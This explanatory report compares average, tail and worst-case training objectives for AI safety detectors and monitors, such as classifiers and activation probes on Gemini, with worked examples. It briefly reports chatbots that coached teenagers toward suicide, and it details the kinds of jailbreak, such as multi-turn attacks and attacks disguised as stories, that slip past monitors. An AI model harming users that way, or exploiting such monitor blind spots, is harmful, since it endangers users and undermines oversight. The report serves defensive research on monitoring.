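# Average, tail and worst-case training objectives for AI safety detectors

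## Detectors, their losses and the ways to summarise them

An AI safety detector is a trained system that scores text, or a model's internal activity, for a safety-relevant property, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or a sign of deception. If the score is high enough, the detector raises an alarm, and the company that runs the model can block the exchange or send it for closer inspection. A detector that runs during deployment is called a monitor.

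Developers train a detector by adjusting its parameters until it makes small errors on a set of examples. Each example yields a loss, a number that grows with the size of the error. An optimiser can minimise only one number, so developers need a rule that combines the thousands or millions of losses from a training set into a single figure. That rule is almost always the average. *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk* (Holland and Tanabe, 2021) treats the average as one choice among others, and notes that a model with the best possible average can still do very badly on a small group or in a rare catastrophe. Other rules use only the worst few per cent of the losses, or only the largest loss.

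### Three kinds of detector

A text classifier reads text and returns a score. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes one with three billion parameters. Its input consists of an instruction that sets how strict to be, a yes/no question (such as "does this content promote violence?") and the content itself. The training set has about 54.1 million such samples, each with its correct answer. The same passage can have the answer "yes" for one question and "no" for another.

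The loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A probability of 90% on the right answer costs about 0.1. At 50% the loss is 0.69, at 0.7% it is about 5, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. In use, the classifier needs only the model's raw scores for the two possible answers, z(yes) and z(no), and turns them into a safety score between 0 and 1:

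s = exp(z(yes)) / [exp(z(yes)) + exp(z(no))]

An activation probe is a much smaller classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect cyber-offensive requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. They used the activations for every token (a word or part of one) at a single middle layer. Their simplest probe multiplies each token's activations by a learned vector of weights, averages the results over the prompt, adds a constant and converts the sum into a probability p that the prompt is an attack. The loss is again cross-entropy, which is −log p if the prompt is an attack and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless. Since the language model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation.

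The dictionary, or sparse autoencoder, also reads activations but learns without labels. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out the usual form. An encoder turns a vector of activations x into a list z of feature values, often longer than x itself but with nearly every entry at zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from z. If x̂ is the rebuilt vector, the loss on one example is

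‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the absolute feature values times a constant λ that the developer picks. A larger λ drives more features to zero. A common variant called TopK keeps the K largest features, zeroes the rest and drops the penalty.

A large loss in a classifier or probe marks a confident wrong verdict, whereas in a dictionary it marks an activation that the learned features describe poorly, harmful or not. To use a dictionary as a detector, somebody must work out what a feature stands for, typically by asking a language model what the texts that activate it have in common, and then use that feature as a score. Peng and colleagues accept that simpler methods have often done better at detecting concepts that a developer can name in advance. In one evaluation they review, Kantamneni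 and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 tasks and found that those that used dictionary features did not beat those that used the raw activations. Peng and colleagues think dictionaries are more useful for finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

### Loss, summary and threshold

A developer can choose the individual loss, the aggregate loss and the alarm threshold separately, though people often conflate these decisions. The names of the first two come from *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning* (Hu, Wang and Lyu, 2022). The individual loss, such as cross-entropy, measures the model's error on one example. The aggregate loss combines the individual losses into the number that training minimises. The alarm threshold, chosen after training, is the score above which the detector raises an alarm.

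*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) trained some safety classifiers with a weighted loss and others with focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that shrinks the penalty on examples the classifier already gets right. These changes to the loss on individual examples did not determine the threshold, which was set separately for each fine-tuned classifier using validation data.

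The distinction between loss and summary is less clear in practice, because a developer can change the summary by changing the data. The training data for *Shieldstral* had fewer harmful samples than harmless ones, so its developers made several reworded copies of each harmful sample. In an average, k copies of an example count roughly as much as one copy with k times the loss. The training rule is still an average, but over data in which harmful samples have a larger share.

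Two rates describe how a detector performs at a given threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it lets through. Lowering the threshold never lowers the false alarm rate or raises the miss rate. Both rates depend heavily on which cases are counted. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study flagged 0.7% of short everyday prompts, but 6.71% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. It missed 8.58% of short attack prompts and 42.46% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

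Neither rate appears in the training loss, because both are based on counts of errors. A count stays flat and then jumps as the parameters change, so an optimiser has no slope to follow. Training uses cross-entropy instead, as a smooth substitute, or surrogate loss.

Developers set thresholds in different ways. *Shieldstral* uses a score threshold of 0.5. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrated the thresholds of a system that guards Anthropic's models so that it would refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data, with a weight of 50 on false alarms over everyday prompts, 5 on misses and 2 on false alarms over harmless prompts that look like attacks. These weights affected the threshold and the choice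 of the best among 100 training runs with different random starts, but not the cross-entropy loss that trained the probe.

Moving a threshold can't substitute for changing the aggregate loss, because the two affect the detector differently. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) explains the difference for logistic regression, where the boundary between "harmful" and "harmless" is a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. A new threshold shifts the boundary without changing its slope, while a new aggregate loss can change the slope and therefore the order in which the detector ranks the examples.

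### Five summaries

Write ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N for the losses on N examples. The average is

(1/N) × (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_N)

and choosing the parameters that make it smallest is empirical risk minimisation. Kramár and colleagues minimise the sum instead, which has the same solution because N is fixed.

Value at risk (VaR) is a measure from finance. For a tail fraction α, it is the smallest level z such that at most a fraction α of the losses exceed z. With α = 5%, at least 95% of the losses are at or below VaR.

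Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst fraction α of the losses. For N losses, when αN is a whole number k, CVaR is the average of the k largest. Holland and Tanabe note that k = N gives the ordinary average and k = 1 gives the maximum. CVaR is also known in finance as expected shortfall, and Acerbi and Tasche (2001) proved in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that the two are the same quantity.

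The tilted loss has a parameter t in place of a tail fraction:

(1/t) × log[(1/N) × (exp(tℓ₁) + … + exp(tℓ_N))]

The exponential inflates large losses far more than small ones, and the logarithm returns the result to the original scale. Li and colleagues show that the tilted loss approaches the average as t goes to 0 and the maximum as t grows. A negative t gives large losses less weight.

The worst-case loss is the highest loss over a stated set, which may contain training examples, groups of examples or altered versions of an input. The set has to be stated because some losses, such as cross-entropy, have no upper limit, so the worst case over all conceivable data can be infinite. Holland and Tanabe give the example of guessing the mean of a normal distribution, where an observation can lie arbitrarily far from any guess.

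In this report, α is the size of the tail, so α = 5% refers to the worst 5% of losses. Acerbi and Tasche also use α this way and describe expected shortfall as the "average loss in the worst 100α% cases", though in their formulas losses are low values rather than high ones. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) uses α for the confidence level, so its CVaR at 0.95 is CVaR at α = 5% here. Holland and Tanabe call the confidence level β.

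### Ten losses, worked through

Suppose a detector has a loss of 0.1 on nine examples and a loss of 5 on the tenth. If the loss is cross-entropy, the detector gave the right answer a probability of about 90% on each of the nine and about 0.7% on the tenth. Let α be 20%, so that the tail holds two examples. The average loss is 5.9/10 = 0.59. VaR is 0.1, the smallest value that at most two of the ten losses exceed. CVaR is the mean of the two largest losses, 5 and 0.1, which is 2.55. The tilted loss at t = 1 is the logarithm of (9 × 1.105 + 148.4)/10, or about 2.76. The maximum is 5.

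The table gives these values for the original losses and for two separate changes, one making the single bad loss ten times worse and the other making seven of the good losses perfect.

| Summary | Nine losses of 0.1, one of 5 | The 5 becomes 50 | Seven of the 0.1s become 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.59 | 5.09 | 0.52 |
| VaR, α = 20% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CVaR, α = 20% | 2.55 | 25.05 | 2.55 |
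| Tilted loss, t = 1 | 2.76 | 47.70 | 2.76 |
| Maximum | 5 | 50 | 5 |

The average depends on every loss, but rare large losses have little effect on it when there are many examples. Here the bad example adds 0.49 to the average; among ten thousand examples, the same failure would add 0.00049. The average also doesn't distinguish one severe failure from mediocre performance throughout. A detector that gave the right answer a probability of about 55% on all ten examples would have a loss of 0.59 on each, and therefore the same average.

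VaR stays at 0.1 however bad the tenth example gets. Sarykalin and colleagues regard this as a strength or a weakness depending on the purpose, because it keeps VaR stable when the extreme losses are poorly known but also leaves very large risks unrecorded. VaR can also jump as α changes, from 0.1 at α = 10% to 5 just below 10%. CVaR changes smoothly with α, and it satisfies a set of axioms for risk measures that VaR does not fully satisfy.

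CVaR rises with the bad loss and is unaffected by improvements outside the tail. In the ten-loss example, it averages exactly the worst 20% of the examples, which are the bad one and one of the nine tied at 0.1. If α were 15%, it would average the bad example and half of another, giving 5.05/1.5, or about 3.37. CVaR is often described as "the average of the losses beyond VaR", which Sarykalin and colleagues warn is slightly wrong. The mean of the losses strictly above VaR is 5, and the mean of those at or above VaR is 0.59, because all ten qualify. Neither equals CVaR.

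The tilted loss depends on every example, but the seven perfect predictions lower it only from 2.762 to 2.758. Li and colleagues show that training on it amounts to weighting each example in proportion to exp(t × loss). At t = 1, the bad example gets 94% of the weight, compared with 10% under the average. The choice of t matters a great deal, since the same ten losses give a tilted loss of 0.71 at t = 0.1 and 4.77 at t = 10.

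The maximum depends on one example alone. The other nine losses could rise from 0.1 to 4.9 and it would still be 5.

All of these except VaR are forms of distributionally robust optimisation, which *General Risk Measures for Robust Machine Learning* (Chouzenoux, Gérard and Pesquet, 2019) connects to the risk measures used in finance. In this scheme, an opponent shifts weight between training examples, within set limits, to make the weighted average loss as high as possible, and training minimises that highest value. The result is the ordinary average if the opponent cannot shift any weight, the maximum if it can put all the weight on the largest loss, and CVaR if no example may carry more than 1/(αN) of the weight. With ten examples and α = 20%, that cap is one half, so if the two largest losses are 5 and 0.1, CVaR is 2.55. For positive t, the tilted loss replaces the cap with a penalty on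 uneven weights.

The ten losses also show the limits of a threshold. Suppose the tenth example is an attack and the other nine are harmless. The detector then gives the attack a harm score of about 0.007 and each harmless case about 0.095. A threshold low enough to catch the attack would also flag all nine harmless cases. Only different training or a different detector could give the attack a higher score than the harmless cases.

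People disagree about which of these numbers training should minimise. Some favour the average, with a cautious alarm threshold to guard against misses. Others favour the loss in the tail, through CVaR or a tilted loss, arguing that rare large losses are the failures a safety detector exists to prevent. A third view favours the worst case over a stated set, for those who argue that an attacker will look for the input the detector handles worst.

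## The case for average loss with a cautious alarm threshold

Those who favour average loss argue that training should only estimate how likely an input is to be harmful. The developer should then set the alarm threshold based on how much harm and how many false alarms are tolerable. If training also makes the detector cautious, its scores no longer estimate how likely harm is.

### Why the average recovers the probability of harm

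Suppose that one in ten of the people who send a certain prompt intend harm, so that 10% of its copies in the training data carry the label "harmful". If the detector gives this prompt a probability q, its average cross-entropy over the copies is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

with p = 0.1. The slope of this expression in q is (q − p)/[q(1 − q)], which is negative below p and positive above it, so the loss is lowest at q = p and nowhere else. It is 0.33 at q = 10%, compared with 0.47 for an overconfident 1% and 0.69 for a cautious 50%. Minimising the largest loss instead would push q to 50%, whether one copy in ten was harmful or nine.

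The average loss over the whole training set is a weighted sum of such terms, one for each distinct input. A detector with enough capacity can set q for one input without changing it for the others, so with enough data, minimizing the average loss gives the true probability for every input. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) classes cross-entropy as a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is lowest only at the true probability.

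### From a probability to an alarm

Let c_miss be the cost of letting a harmful input through and c_false the cost of an alarm on a harmless one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. For an input with probability p of harm, an alarm costs (1 − p) × c_false on average, and no alarm costs p × c_miss. The alarm is cheaper when p × c_miss exceeds (1 − p) × c_false, which rearranges to

p > c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

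If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. A prompt with a 3% chance of being harmful then sets off the alarm. Such alarms are false 97 times in 100, but if a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.97 units with the alarm and 2.97 without it. If the developer later decides that a miss is 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1% and the detector stays the same.

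Costs can also differ from one input to the next. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of its value. Refusing a payment gains $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was not. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it is above about 2%. The bank can use the same model to estimate the probability in both cases and change only the threshold. A safety team could likewise set a lower threshold for suspected weapons requests than for suspected spam.

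The alarm rule also gives a reason to train on cross-entropy before anyone has settled the costs of misses and false alarms. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, suppose a miss costs 1/t and a false alarm costs 1/(1 − t), which makes t the right threshold. The detector misses a harmful example with score q at every threshold above q. Integrating 1/t from q to 1 gives −log q, which is the example's cross-entropy. As Ferrer and Ramos explain, cross-entropy is in this sense the cost of decisions averaged evenly over all thresholds. A developer who will only use thresholds near 1% is therefore training for many thresholds that will never matter. That does no harm to a detector that can fit the probability everywhere, but a smaller one may use too much of its capacity on probabilities far from 1%.

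### The best score at every false alarm rate

Many developers cannot put a price on a miss but can say how many false alarms their users will tolerate. A result that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 covers this case. Define the likelihood ratio of an input x as

L(x) = P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless)

that is, how common x is among harmful inputs relative to harmless ones. The Neyman-Pearson lemma considers all rules whose false alarm rate stays within a given limit. None of them has a lower miss rate than the rule that raises an alarm when L(x) exceeds a cut-off, with the cut-off set so that the false alarm rate equals the limit.

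The reasoning resembles shopping on a budget. Each kind of input that triggers the alarm uses up some of the permitted false alarms and catches some of the harm, so the best plan starts with the kinds that catch the most harm per false alarm. Imagine four kinds of prompt:

| Kind of prompt | Share of harmful prompts | Share of harmless prompts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.1% | 500 |
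| B | 30% | 1% | 30 |
| C | 15% | 10% | 1.5 |
| D | 5% | 88.9% | 0.06 |

If the false alarm rate is limited to 0.1%, the detector should flag A, which catches half of the harm. If the limit is 1.1%, it can also flag B and catch 80%. A detector that ranked B above A would reach a false alarm rate of 1% after catching only 30%. The order A, B, C, D is right for every limit.

Bayes' rule connects this to the probability of harm. If π is the overall share of harmful inputs, then

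p / (1 − p) = L × π / (1 − π)

so p rises whenever L rises, and both put the inputs in the same order. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) accordingly describes the probability of the harmful class as the best score both for minimising costs and for tests of the Neyman-Pearson kind. *Confidence Sets and Hypothesis Testing in a Likelihood-Free Inference Setting* (2020) proves the link from the training side: a test statistic built from a classifier equals the likelihood ratio statistic if the classifier reaches the minimum of cross-entropy.

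A detector that has learned the true probability therefore has the lowest possible miss rate at every false alarm rate, and no tail or worst-case objective can improve on it. This guarantee holds for a fixed mix of harmful inputs. If attackers switch to kinds of input that were rare in that mix, the likelihood ratio changes and the old ranking may no longer be the best.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, chose thresholds by a rule much like the lemma's. Their system, a predecessor of the one Cunningham and colleagues calibrated, guards a language model with one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. After training the classifiers with cross-entropy, Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) within set limits on false alarms. One limit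 was 0.5 percentage points of extra false alarms on multi-turn WildChat conversations. With the classifiers, the model blocked 95% of the jailbreak attempts that the developers had held back from training, compared with 14% without them, and refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic.

### How Google DeepMind set the threshold for its Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed the probes that Google runs on Gemini, trained on plain cross-entropy and expressed their priorities only in the validation weights: 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for misses and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. Their dataset lists show no such security questions in the validation data, so the weight of 2 seems to have affected only the test score.

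A single missed attack counts far more than a single false alarm, even though the false alarm rate has a weight of 50 and the miss rate only 5, because harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. A one-percentage-point rise in the false alarm rate then affects 9,999 times as many prompts as the same rise in the miss rate. With ten times the weight on the false alarm rate, one miss counts as much as 9,999/10, or about 1,000, false alarms. By the alarm rule, the probe should then flag any prompt with more than a 0.1% chance of being an attack. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, a miss would count as much as about 100 false alarms.

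Kramár and colleagues justify the weights on the grounds that attacks are rare and that they wanted a detector that almost never flags ordinary prompts. They considered occasional alarms on security questions acceptable.

The threshold on the probe's raw score is far above 0.1%, because attacks made up 1,969 of the 3,175 listed training prompts, or 62%. Elkan shows how to adjust a probability when the share of harmful cases changes, provided that nothing else about the harmful and harmless groups does. The conversion multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by the new ratio of harmful to harmless cases and divides by the old one. For a probe that had learned its training data perfectly, a 0.1% chance of an attack in traffic with one attack in 10,000 would correspond to a raw score of about 94%. Choosing the threshold from measured error rates makes the conversion unnecessary, because only the order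 of the scores then matters.

The weight on misses was originally 1. Kramár and colleagues found that this gave few false alarms but extremely high miss rates, and raised it to 5. The table compares the results for the probe design they selected for further study.

| Error on test data | Weight 5 on misses | Weight 1 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.21% |
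| False alarms, harmless security questions | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Misses, short attacks | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Misses, attacks spread over several turns | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Misses, attacks disguised as stories | 42.46% | 69.61% |

Since the weights also guided the choice among training runs, the two columns may come from different runs as well as different thresholds.

### Practical advantages

Changing a detector's threshold is easy and can make a detector that looks useless perform well. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) tested probes on a different interface, in which a language model acts as an agent. At one layer of the model Qwen, the probe still ranked the cases perfectly, but with the old threshold its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on the two classes) was 0.500, no better than guessing. Setting a new threshold on 12 scenarios, with the probe's weights frozen, raised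 it to 0.972. For probes on two other models, the same adjustment raised balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 1.000 (Gemma) and from 0.521 to 0.924 (Mistral). These are favourable cases, since a new threshold can only help where the ranking is already good. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compared several statistical methods for raising alarms during deployment and also found a single calibrated threshold simple yet effective.

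The threshold does need its own fresh data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) calculates that certifying with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 5% takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. These cases don't measure how much harm the detector catches.

Training on the average loss also uses every example, whereas a tail objective with α = 5% would use about 159 of the 3,175 Gemini training prompts at any one step. Hard examples still have more influence than easy ones, because the slope of cross-entropy is steeper where the detector is more wrong. On the log-odds scale, each example's slope has a size equal to the gap between the predicted probability and the label. If nine examples have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 5, the gaps are about 0.095 and 0.993, so the one high-loss example supplies 54% of the total.

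### When the detector is too small

However, the pull of a single example cannot exceed 1, so the bad example would supply only 0.1% of the total pull among ten thousand examples. If a detector such as a small probe cannot fit every input at once, it must make errors somewhere, and minimizing average loss allows those errors to fall on rare kinds of harm.

*Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra, 2010) shows that the argument for the threshold depends on whether the model can represent the true probability. If it can, then with enough data, a change in the penalties for errors requires only a new threshold, not retraining. Otherwise, the best detector depends on the penalties. In a simulation with two features, the best straight boundary between the classes turned as the penalties changed, and the best boundaries at the two extremes were perpendicular.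 Training on average loss gave a boundary with the same slope whatever the penalties.

How much this hurt performance varied between tests. On two small real datasets, of 306 and 748 examples, including error costs in training brought little benefit. On two larger datasets, of about 19,000 and 33,000 examples, directly minimising a smoothed version of the total cost worked visibly better than moving the threshold. In a test on 1,000 loan applicants at a German bank, training on the ordinary average loss and then adjusting the threshold earned 3.0 marks per applicant, while training on a weighted average earned 19.8. The difference was statistically significant in a paired test, though the standard errors on the two figures were 18.1 and 14.7 marks. All these models were linear, with at most 15 features.

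The Gemini probes may be an example of the same weakness. Only 41 of the 3,175 training prompts were attacks spread over several turns. If the probe's loss on each of them were 5 instead of 0.1, the average loss would rise by only 0.06. In testing, the selected probe missed 26.25% of these attacks, about three times its miss rate on short ones. Rarity is probably not the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given instructions instead of this training, also missed more of the multi-turn attacks (13.51%) than the short ones (8.58%).

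One reply is to keep average loss and use a better detector. Trained with the same loss, a simple linear probe missed 70.48% of known jailbreaks, while the selected design missed 2.41%. Kramár and colleagues suspect their training settings suited larger probes, so capacity may not explain the whole gap.

Another option is to change the data. Dmochowski and colleagues recommend weighting each example's loss by the cost of getting it wrong, which has the same effect as changing the proportions in the training set. Elkan advises training on the data as they come, because changing the balance between harmful and harmless examples has little effect on some standard learning methods beyond what adjusting the threshold could do. Changing the balance among kinds of harm, however, alters the likelihood ratio and so can change how the detector ranks examples.

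Dmochowski and colleagues also warn that weighting a few examples heavily can cause overfitting, where a model learns accidents of its training data. In the Gemini data, each multi-turn attack would need about 47 times the weight of a short attack for the two groups to count equally, and the probe would then depend heavily on 41 conversations.

Collecting more data avoids that problem. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers caught more jailbreaks at a fixed false alarm rate when they trained on more examples, and generally also when they reworded the examples in more ways. Their first prototype, with thresholds set to prioritize robustness, refused about 44% of real traffic. For a later version in the same domain, they broadened the harmless training data, reworded examples in more ways and reset the thresholds. That version had a false alarm rate of about 1.74% and let fewer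 attacks through.

Developers can reweight or collect examples only for the kinds of attack they know are underrepresented. Once tests show that a probe misses multi-turn attacks, developers can add more of those attacks to the training data. A kind of attack that nobody has identified keeps its small share of the average, however large its losses are.

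## The case for minimising the loss in the tail

Supporters of a tail objective would train a detector on the few per cent of examples where its loss is highest. Because this objective selects examples by their loss, it gives extra weight to any kind of attack the detector handles badly, even if nobody has identified it.

### From rare harm to tail loss

The argument starts from the claim that serious harm is concentrated in rare cases. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, point to chatbots that coached teenagers toward suicide or drew adults with no history of mental illness into weeks of delusion. They stress that a system can do this while passing every aggregate benchmark.

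The second premise is that common cases dominate an average. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, note that very safe responses can offset harmful ones in an expected value. The same applies to a detector's average loss. Across 10,000 examples, reducing the loss by 0.001 on 9,999 of them improves the average twice as much as reducing the loss on the remaining example from 5 to 0.

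The third premise is that gradient descent changes a detector's parameters in the direction that reduces the objective fastest. When the objective is the average loss, thousands of easy examples can outweigh a rare hard one, so a small detector will use its capacity on the common examples. Developers who want it to handle the rare ones have to give them more weight in the objective.

The third premise matters only for a detector that can't fit every example. The first premise also doesn't fully support the conclusion, because the cases with the highest loss are the ones the detector gets most wrong, and these may not be the most harmful. A harmless chemistry question that the detector confidently classifies as an attack also has a high loss. If harmful examples are scarce in the training data, the 5% of cases with the highest loss could consist mostly of such questions.

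In *Risk-Averse Classification*, Vitt, Dentcheva and Xiong (2018) train support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, and apply a separate risk measure to the errors in each class. They prove that this is equivalent to minimising a weighted average whose weights on individual examples are unequal and not known in advance. A safety team could use the average for harmless inputs and CVaR for harmful ones.

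### The training step for CVaR

CVaR looks awkward to minimise, because the worst examples change whenever the parameters do. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, solved this problem for investment portfolios with a technique that calculates VaR and optimises CVaR at the same time. In the notation used here, their formula is

CVaR = min over η of { η + [max(0, ℓ₁ − η) + … + max(0, ℓ_N − η)] / (αN) }

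where η is a trial cut-off. Raising η slightly increases the first term by the same amount and shrinks the excess of every loss above the cut-off. The slope is therefore 1 minus the share of losses above η divided by α. It reaches zero when exactly a fraction α of the losses lie above the cut-off, which puts η at VaR.

For the ten losses used earlier (nine of 0.1 and one of 5, with α = 20%), the expression in braces is 2.95 at η = 0, 2.55 at η = 0.1, 3 at η = 1 and 5 at η = 5. The minimum, 2.55, is the CVaR, and it occurs at η = 0.1, which is the VaR.

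An optimiser can adjust η and the detector's parameters together. For a linear probe with cross-entropy, the whole expression is convex, so there are no false minima to get stuck in. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Compute the loss on every example in the batch.
2. Find the cut-off that leaves a fraction α of the losses above it.
3. Drop the gradients of the examples below the cut-off.
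4. Multiply the remaining gradients by 1/α and average over the whole batch.

In the ten-loss example, 1/α is 5, so the weight on the bad example rises from 10% to 50%. The nine examples tied at the cut-off share the other 50%, in any proportion. Because the detector is nearly right on those nine, their losses have small gradients with respect to the log-odds, and the bad example supplies about 91% of the total weighted gradient magnitude.

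The second step is unreliable with small batches. The 5% tail of a 32-example batch is 1.6 examples, too few to set a reliable cut-off. Horwitz and colleagues show that estimating a risk measure from m samples generally introduces a bias of order 1/m, which further training steps do not remove. One remedy is to keep η as a running parameter, raising it when more than a fraction α of the losses in a batch exceed it and lowering it otherwise. Liu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the cut-off for each prompt. In most of their tests, this worked better than an older method that ranked the sampled responses and trained on the worst.

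### The training step for the tilted loss

The tilted loss needs no cut-off. Its gradient weights are proportional to exp(t × loss) and sum to 1, so example i has the weight

exp(tℓ_i) / [exp(tℓ₁) + … + exp(tℓ_N)]

The table compares the weights for the ten losses. The last column combines each weight with the slope of cross-entropy.

| Objective | Weight on the bad example | Weight on each good example | Bad example's share of the total pull |
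|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10% | 10% | 54% |
| Tilted loss, t = 0.1 | 15% | 9.4% | 65% |
| CVaR, α = 20% | 50% | 5.6% (if shared equally) | 91% |
| Tilted loss, t = 1 | 94% | 0.7% | 99% |

Unlike CVaR, the tilted loss does not cap the weight of a single example. At t = 1, each extra unit of loss multiplies an example's weight relative to the others by about 2.7.

Li and colleagues show that for small t, the tilted loss is roughly the average loss plus a penalty on the variance of the losses. For models such as logistic regression, they prove that raising t slightly above zero reduces that variance. The tilted loss also stays convex for positive t if the individual losses are convex. But its curvature can grow in proportion to t, so large values of t require smaller training steps. In their case studies, training took up to two or three times as long as training on the average loss.

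CVaR and the tilted loss can both improve when the average loss gets worse. Suppose a change to the detector cuts the largest of ten losses from 5 to 3 but raises the other nine from 0.1 to 0.4. The average rises from 0.59 to 0.66, but CVaR falls from 2.55 to 1.70 and the tilted loss at t = 1 falls from 2.76 to 1.21.

Whether that trade is worth making depends on how it changes the scores. If the bad example is an attack and the others are harmless, the attack's harm score rises from 0.7% to 5%, while the harmless scores rise from 9.5% to 33%. The tail loss falls by a third, but the detector is no more useful because it still ranks the attack below all the harmless examples.

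### A bound for groups that nobody has named

The main theoretical attraction of CVaR is that it limits the average loss of subpopulations. If a group makes up at least a fraction α of the examples, its average loss cannot exceed CVaR at α. This is because no set of k examples can have a higher average loss than the k examples with the largest losses, and that highest average cannot rise as k grows beyond a fraction α of the examples.

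With ten losses and α = 20%, there are 45 possible pairs of examples, and none has an average loss above 2.55, so the developer doesn't need to know which pair matters. The groups could be languages, topics or styles of attack, and they may overlap. This bound is equivalent to the dual representation of CVaR, in which an opponent shifts weight towards the worst examples, subject to a cap on each example's weight.

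This partly answers the worry that attackers will change their habits, though it doesn't cover wholly new kinds of attack. If traffic shifts towards one of these groups, or any mixture of them, the average loss stays below CVaR, provided that the losses within each group keep the same distribution.

The overall average loss also limits the average loss of each group, but much less tightly. If losses cannot be negative, a group that makes up a share g of the data has an average loss of at most 1/g times the overall average. For a group smaller than α, the limit from CVaR is α/g times CVaR. The 41 multi-turn attacks made up 1.3% of the Gemini probe's training data, so their average loss could be at most 77 times the overall average, or 3.9 times CVaR at α = 5%. If CVaR were applied to the 1,969 attacks alone at α = 2%, the multi-turn group's average loss could not exceed CVaR, but the tail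 would contain only about 39 examples.

The tilted loss has a bound that covers groups of every size. It follows from a formula in which Li and colleagues express the tilted loss as the highest weighted average, less a penalty for uneven weights. A group with share g has an average loss of at most

tilted loss + log(1/g)/t

For the ten losses at t = 1, this gives a bound of 4.37 for any pair, which is looser than CVaR's 2.55. For a single example, it gives 5.06, just above the true maximum of 5.

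A bound on loss limits errors only indirectly. A detector with an alarm threshold of 1% misses a harmful example only if the example's score is 1% or less, which means a loss of at least 4.6. If CVaR is 0.5, the miss rate in any sufficiently large group of harmful examples is therefore at most 0.5/4.6, or 11%. But a harmless example can set off the alarm with a loss of only about 0.01, so the same CVaR gives no useful bound on false alarms. Raising the threshold to 94% limits false alarms in a sufficiently large harmless group to 18%, but it makes the bound on misses useless, and 18% is still far above the rates of 1% or less that developers aim for.

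### Tail training of language models

Recent experiments with tail objectives on safety data have trained policies (language models that write responses) rather than detectors. Their results show whether a tail objective can improve the worst outcomes in a related problem, and with what trade-offs.

Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned language models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired responses with labels for helpfulness and harm. In their method, a policy learns to write responses that a preference model favours over an opponent's. The baseline maximises this preference, averaged across the opponent's possible responses. The other versions replace the average with CVaR or entropic risk, the finance term for the tilted loss.

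A policy won when a language model judge preferred its response and a separate cost model rated that response safer than the opponent's. The table gives average win rates, in per cent, on the worst 12.5% of prompts for samples of 100.

| Training objective | Random prompts | Safety and helpfulness conflict | Most severe harms | Less severe harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 27.1 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 50.8 |
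| Entropic risk, level 10 | 37.1 | 40.3 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| Entropic risk, level 5 | 30.8 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| CVaR, α = 25% | 36.8 | 37.2 | 56.5 | 49.4 |
| CVaR, α = 12.5% | 30.8 | 34.2 | 56.8 | 48.6 |

Horwitz and colleagues seem to overstate their results when they call the picture "unambiguous". The ten-point gain on random prompts comes from the best of several variants and rests on 12 or 13 prompts, with a spread of 12.3 points for the baseline and 9.5 for the new policy. Three of the four tail-trained policies in the table did worse than the baseline on both sets of harmful prompts. Training on the worst 12.5% also helped less on the worst 12.5% of random prompts than training on the worst 25% did. The tail used in training was different from the one tested, because it consisted of an opponent's worst responses rather than the worst prompts.

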